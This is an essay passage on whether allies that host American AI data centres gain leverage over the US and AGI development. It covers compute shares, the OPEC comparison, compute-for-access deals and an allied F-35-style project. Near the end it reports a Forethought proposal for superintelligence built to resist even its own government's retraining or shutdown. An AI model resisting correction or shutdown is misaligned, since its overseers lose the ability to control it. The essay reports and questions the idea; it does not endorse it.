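Hosts, too, have reason to fear sunk costs. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote Simeon Gilding, who once ran Australia's signals intelligence and offensive cyber operations. His team asked what it could do with China's legal power to direct a company that supplied another country's 5G network. It concluded that it could do almost anything, partly because the customer would have spent too much to back out. An ally that runs its economy on American chips and models would depend on the United States in much the same way.

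### What allies would bring to a coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States should accept some dependence on democratic allies because it cannot build enough on its own. They cite a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that AI data centres worldwide will draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The United States generates about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and China about 9,500. Adding the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea closes much of the gap, and including India puts the democracies well ahead. The Gulf states together generate only about 800 terawatt-hours.

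An ally helps only if it has power to spare or can add it quickly, which favours Finland and Canada over Britain and Germany. Total generation is a poor guide to what allies can offer, since customers already use most of it. Running 100 gigawatts all year would take 876 terawatt-hours, a fifth of current American output.

According to the paper, sharing construction among several allied countries would also reduce political opposition, because voters in each would be less likely to feel that they are carrying the whole burden. But Norwegians may be even less willing than Texans to accept a data centre for a Californian company. A say in how companies develop AI would give them a better reason to accept it, so this argument for building in allied countries depends on the host having some leverage.

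Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide the infrastructure to gain "a substantial say" over safety tests and permitted uses, because a government can more easily inspect, tax and bargain with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves its citizens from another continent. They concede that a host does not automatically control the models trained on its soil and will still need foreign chips and regular updates.

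Hosting may matter less to a country's leverage than the paper suggests. The European Union has under 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing, yet its AI Act binds every American developer that sells there. Norway and Canada have much smaller markets, so they have more to gain from hosting.

### The oil-exporter comparison

The paper's boldest claim is that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of AI computing could have power like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Countries can't stockpile AI output as they can oil, so losing even a single-digit percentage of world supply would probably hurt immediately. The country or bloc would have this leverage only if its threat to take the computing offline were credible.

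Few allies are likely to reach that share. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, examined the idea in *Datacenter Delusions* after the Emirati deal of May 2025. He put a major oil power's share of world production in the 2010s at around 5 per cent. He expected the EU's gigafactories and France's projects to supply perhaps 2 per cent of the world's AI computing in early 2027. He thought the UAE might reach 5 to 10 per cent if everything went well, with the equivalent of about two million H100 chips by the end of 2026. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold only about 100,000 current chips. Even if each did the work of five H100s, the total would equal about 500,000 H100s, a quarter of his figure for the UAE.

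Oil exporters also own their oil and can sell it to someone else. American companies would own most of the chips in an allied cluster, so the host could shut the chips down but could not offer them to another customer without seizing them. Leicht points out that the host would also need regular deliveries of new chips to keep its leverage.

A host that used its leverage would also weaken it, because AI companies could respond to a power cut by keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Oil-importing countries took a similar precaution after the 1973 crisis, when they created the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency reserves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop with Carnegie, warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its suppliers diversify.

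### Why allies want an assurance

The hosts' case is strongest if AGI could give one country a decisive advantage. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a future in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States produces as much as 99 per cent of the world's economic output. The United States would then hardly need its allies as trading partners and might not need their armies either, so it would have much less reason to keep promises it made when it needed allies.

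Some allies already supply something the United States cannot easily replace, as the Netherlands does with the most advanced chip-making machines. Chatham House, the London research institute, recommends that middle powers specialise in this way. Canada, Norway and Finland have no comparable control over the chip supply, so a large cluster might be the only part of the American AI industry they could physically withhold.

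Forethought proposes that allies build secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. It suggests that they later demand "kill switches" on data centres inside the United States, to destroy the machines if Washington cut off their access. An American president seems very unlikely to agree to that. A cluster in Quebec would give Canada a much weaker form of this leverage without any new device, because Canada could turn off the electricity.

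The essay, whose author lives in Britain and admits bias, also lists reasons to worry about stronger middle powers. A world with more independent powers could be more prone to war and reckless competition, and less able to control technologies such as bioweapons.

### Distrust of Washington

Allies would have less need for such an assurance if they trusted the United States. On 17 January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland that would start at 10 per cent in February and rise to 25 per cent in June, until the United States had a deal to buy the island. The United States already had a military base there under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, but Trump insisted that it needed to own the territory. A country considering an American cluster could reasonably ask whether the cluster would one day give a president a similar reason to want more control. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for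 the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, describes the general fear that a dominant power might want a weaker country's land or a military base, and that the weaker country could do little about it without economic leverage.

Canada has had a longer dispute with the United States. On 1 February 2025 Trump ordered 25 per cent tariffs on most Canadian goods, and that August he raised the rate to 35 per cent for goods outside the North American trade agreement. He also repeatedly said Canada should become the fifty-first state. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, but separate duties on steel and aluminium remained.

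In a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the state of the world "a rupture, not a transition". He urged middle powers to act together, arguing that countries excluded from decisions end up being harmed by them. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

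Forethought suggests that allies keep open the option of turning to China, since a threat to leave works only if they have an alternative. Acting on this suggestion is risky. Canada agreed to lower some trade barriers with China a few days before Carney's speech, and on 24 January Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China.

The US government added to the distrust in mid-2026 when it temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Although the block also applied to Americans, the main reaction abroad, according to Stanford FSI, was concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI models. The memo reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that US assurances count for little unless both sides have leverage.

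Distrust makes leverage more valuable to a host, but it also makes an American-run cluster less attractive. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* notes that Canada committed $2 billion to "sovereign" AI infrastructure, yet American cloud companies still run important parts of it. It argues that many governments welcoming foreign data centres will only rent out "low-value infrastructure" to house someone else's valuable technology. It proposes instead that like-minded states guarantee access to AI through formal agreements, partly modelled on the International Energy Agency.

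### Sites in exchange for access

Leicht has proposed a more modest bargain, "compute-for-access", which he described to 80,000 Hours in mid-2026. A host would offer a developer around a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, and the developer would promise in writing to sell its models in the host country on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington later tried to restrict sales abroad, the developer would have a reason to lobby for an exemption, because it would not want to break its contract and lose the site.

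He prefers deals with companies because governments bring in unrelated disputes. For example, Britain and the United States had a technology agreement that covered data centres, but in December 2025 American negotiators brought up food standards. OpenAI later retreated from its British Stargate project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. It also pulled back from part of Stargate Norway, which became a Microsoft project. These retreats also weaken his proposal, because they show that companies change their plans as readily as governments do.

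No host appears to have obtained such a guarantee by the time of the interview, and Britain would struggle to build fast enough to make the offer. The bargain also covers only models on general sale. When 80,000 Hours asked about models that Washington might restrict for security reasons, Leicht agreed that access would depend mostly on shared security standards and a country's ties to China. Hosting might therefore give a Canadian hospital access to the same model as an American hospital, but it would not give Canada a say in decisions about AGI.

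### An allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving allies a formal role by having the United States, its allies and private companies jointly fund the largest training runs. They would start with a pilot and add money only if it succeeded. The proposal is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the cost and get technology and contracts in proportion to their contributions.

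Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and an American government project on seven criteria. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second to the government project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. His best argument is that several governments would be hard to recruit for a surprise attack, so a rival would have less reason to fear one.

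He would nevertheless put the clusters in the United States, under American guard. He thinks spreading them across countries would be less efficient and make them harder to secure and monitor. The allies' influence would come from their chips, researchers, energy and freedom to leave. But some of these countries, such as Norway, can contribute energy only by hosting, because they can't send electricity to the United States by cable as Quebec can to New York.

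The allies would have limited power over decisions. Belfield expects the American government to decide after informing and consulting them, and they could withdraw if they objected. He would let licensed organisations in each member country run the finished model under monitoring, much as power stations use uranium enriched elsewhere. This would benefit the allies, but it would place the model's weights in several countries.

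The F-35 programme shows that a partner can contribute a lot and still have limited influence. Turkey made more than 900 parts for the aircraft and had paid about $1.4 billion. The United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and found other suppliers. Turkey's contribution delayed its full removal from the supply chain but did not prevent it.

### Allied ownership or American enclaves

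Who owns the site may also affect whether hosting makes an alliance more stable. If a Canadian company owned the cluster and rented it to an American developer, Canada would receive more of the profit and its regulators could check how the developer used the machines. The US government would then find it harder to break a promise about safety or sharing without Canada noticing. An American enclave modeled on Pine Gap would give the host less oversight and could attract protests, especially near a large city.

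If an ally owned the site, the developer would lose the protection of an American operator, and the United States might get fewer promises about how the ally used its own chips. An allied-owned site therefore makes more sense for inference with older models than for the main training run, but that inference gives the ally little say over AGI.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers work together to build what requires scale and keep control over how they use it, so that dependence "does not lead to subordination". Leicht estimates that a full attempt by allied democracies to build a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. They could afford it together, but he doubts that any treasury would agree to pay its share today.

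### Whether the leverage would last until AGI

A host cannot hold the model hostage, because the developer will have copies of the weights at home. It can only withhold computing. Suppose a developer has six months of work left before AGI, can divide it freely among its sites, and loses a share *s* of its computing when a host cuts the power. The remaining work then takes 6 / (1 − *s*) months:

| Share of computing in the host country | Extra time after a power cut |
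|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 days |
| 30 per cent | 2.6 months |
| 50 per cent | 6 months |

If the nearest Chinese rival were three months behind, a host with 10 per cent of the compute could do little more than inconvenience the developer, but a host with 30 per cent could remove most of its lead. Several allies with 10 per cent each could do the same if they acted together, though each would be tempted to make its own deal with Washington.

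A remote switch on the chips would not change these figures, because it would stop the host from using the cluster, but the host only needs to make it idle.

Moving the most important training home would reduce the host's leverage much more. A developer could use its foreign sites for experiments until AGI looked close, then shift that training to Texas, and the host might not notice. The host could ask for a guaranteed share of the final run, but the developer would have good security reasons to refuse. The host would regain some influence after AGI was built, because the developer would want every available chip to run copies of it. That influence would last only until the United States had built enough capacity to do without the foreign sites.

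Forethought also expects the allies' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, and advises them to press their demands early. To enforce any promises they win, the essay proposes designing superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. It acknowledges that a binding version would have to stop even the American government from retraining the system or switching it off, which Americans might regard as insane.

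### Whether Washington would still build

If the US government expected a host to demand a share of AGI, it might keep the clusters at home. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* already argues for building the most advanced data centres in the United States, partly so that American companies capture the value of leading in AI. A host that wanted the clusters would then have to promise not to use its leverage, perhaps by guaranteeing them electricity and immunity from seizure. If Washington believed the promise, the host would lose much of the assurance it had wanted from hosting.

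The United States has so far allowed hosting abroad, agreeing to a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and later relaxing the licensing rules. American officials may believe that host countries will mostly depend on the United States, rather than the reverse. Egan expects the country that leads in deploying computing worldwide to gain "critical leverage" over the rules for using it.

Companies may also want to build abroad because foreign sites could give them leverage against the US government. Forethought cites the government's threats against Anthropic after the company refused to let its AI be used for legal mass surveillance. A developer with half its computing in Canada would be harder to threaten. A president who recognized this would have another reason to block foreign sites, and would need new export rules to do so.

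The size of the host's demand matters more than whether it has leverage. On the Carnegie figures, opening a one-gigawatt site a year sooner is worth about $5.5 billion to its owner. Selling models to Canadians on the same terms as to Americans would cost the owner very little of that, and might earn it money. A right to advance notice of major training runs would cost somewhat more, because it would reveal the developer's plans. A veto over AGI would be unacceptable to almost any American government. An ally is therefore most likely to get both the cluster and some assurance if it asks for access and consultation, puts them in a treaty before construction starts, and reserves the right to cut the power only after a clear breach of those terms.
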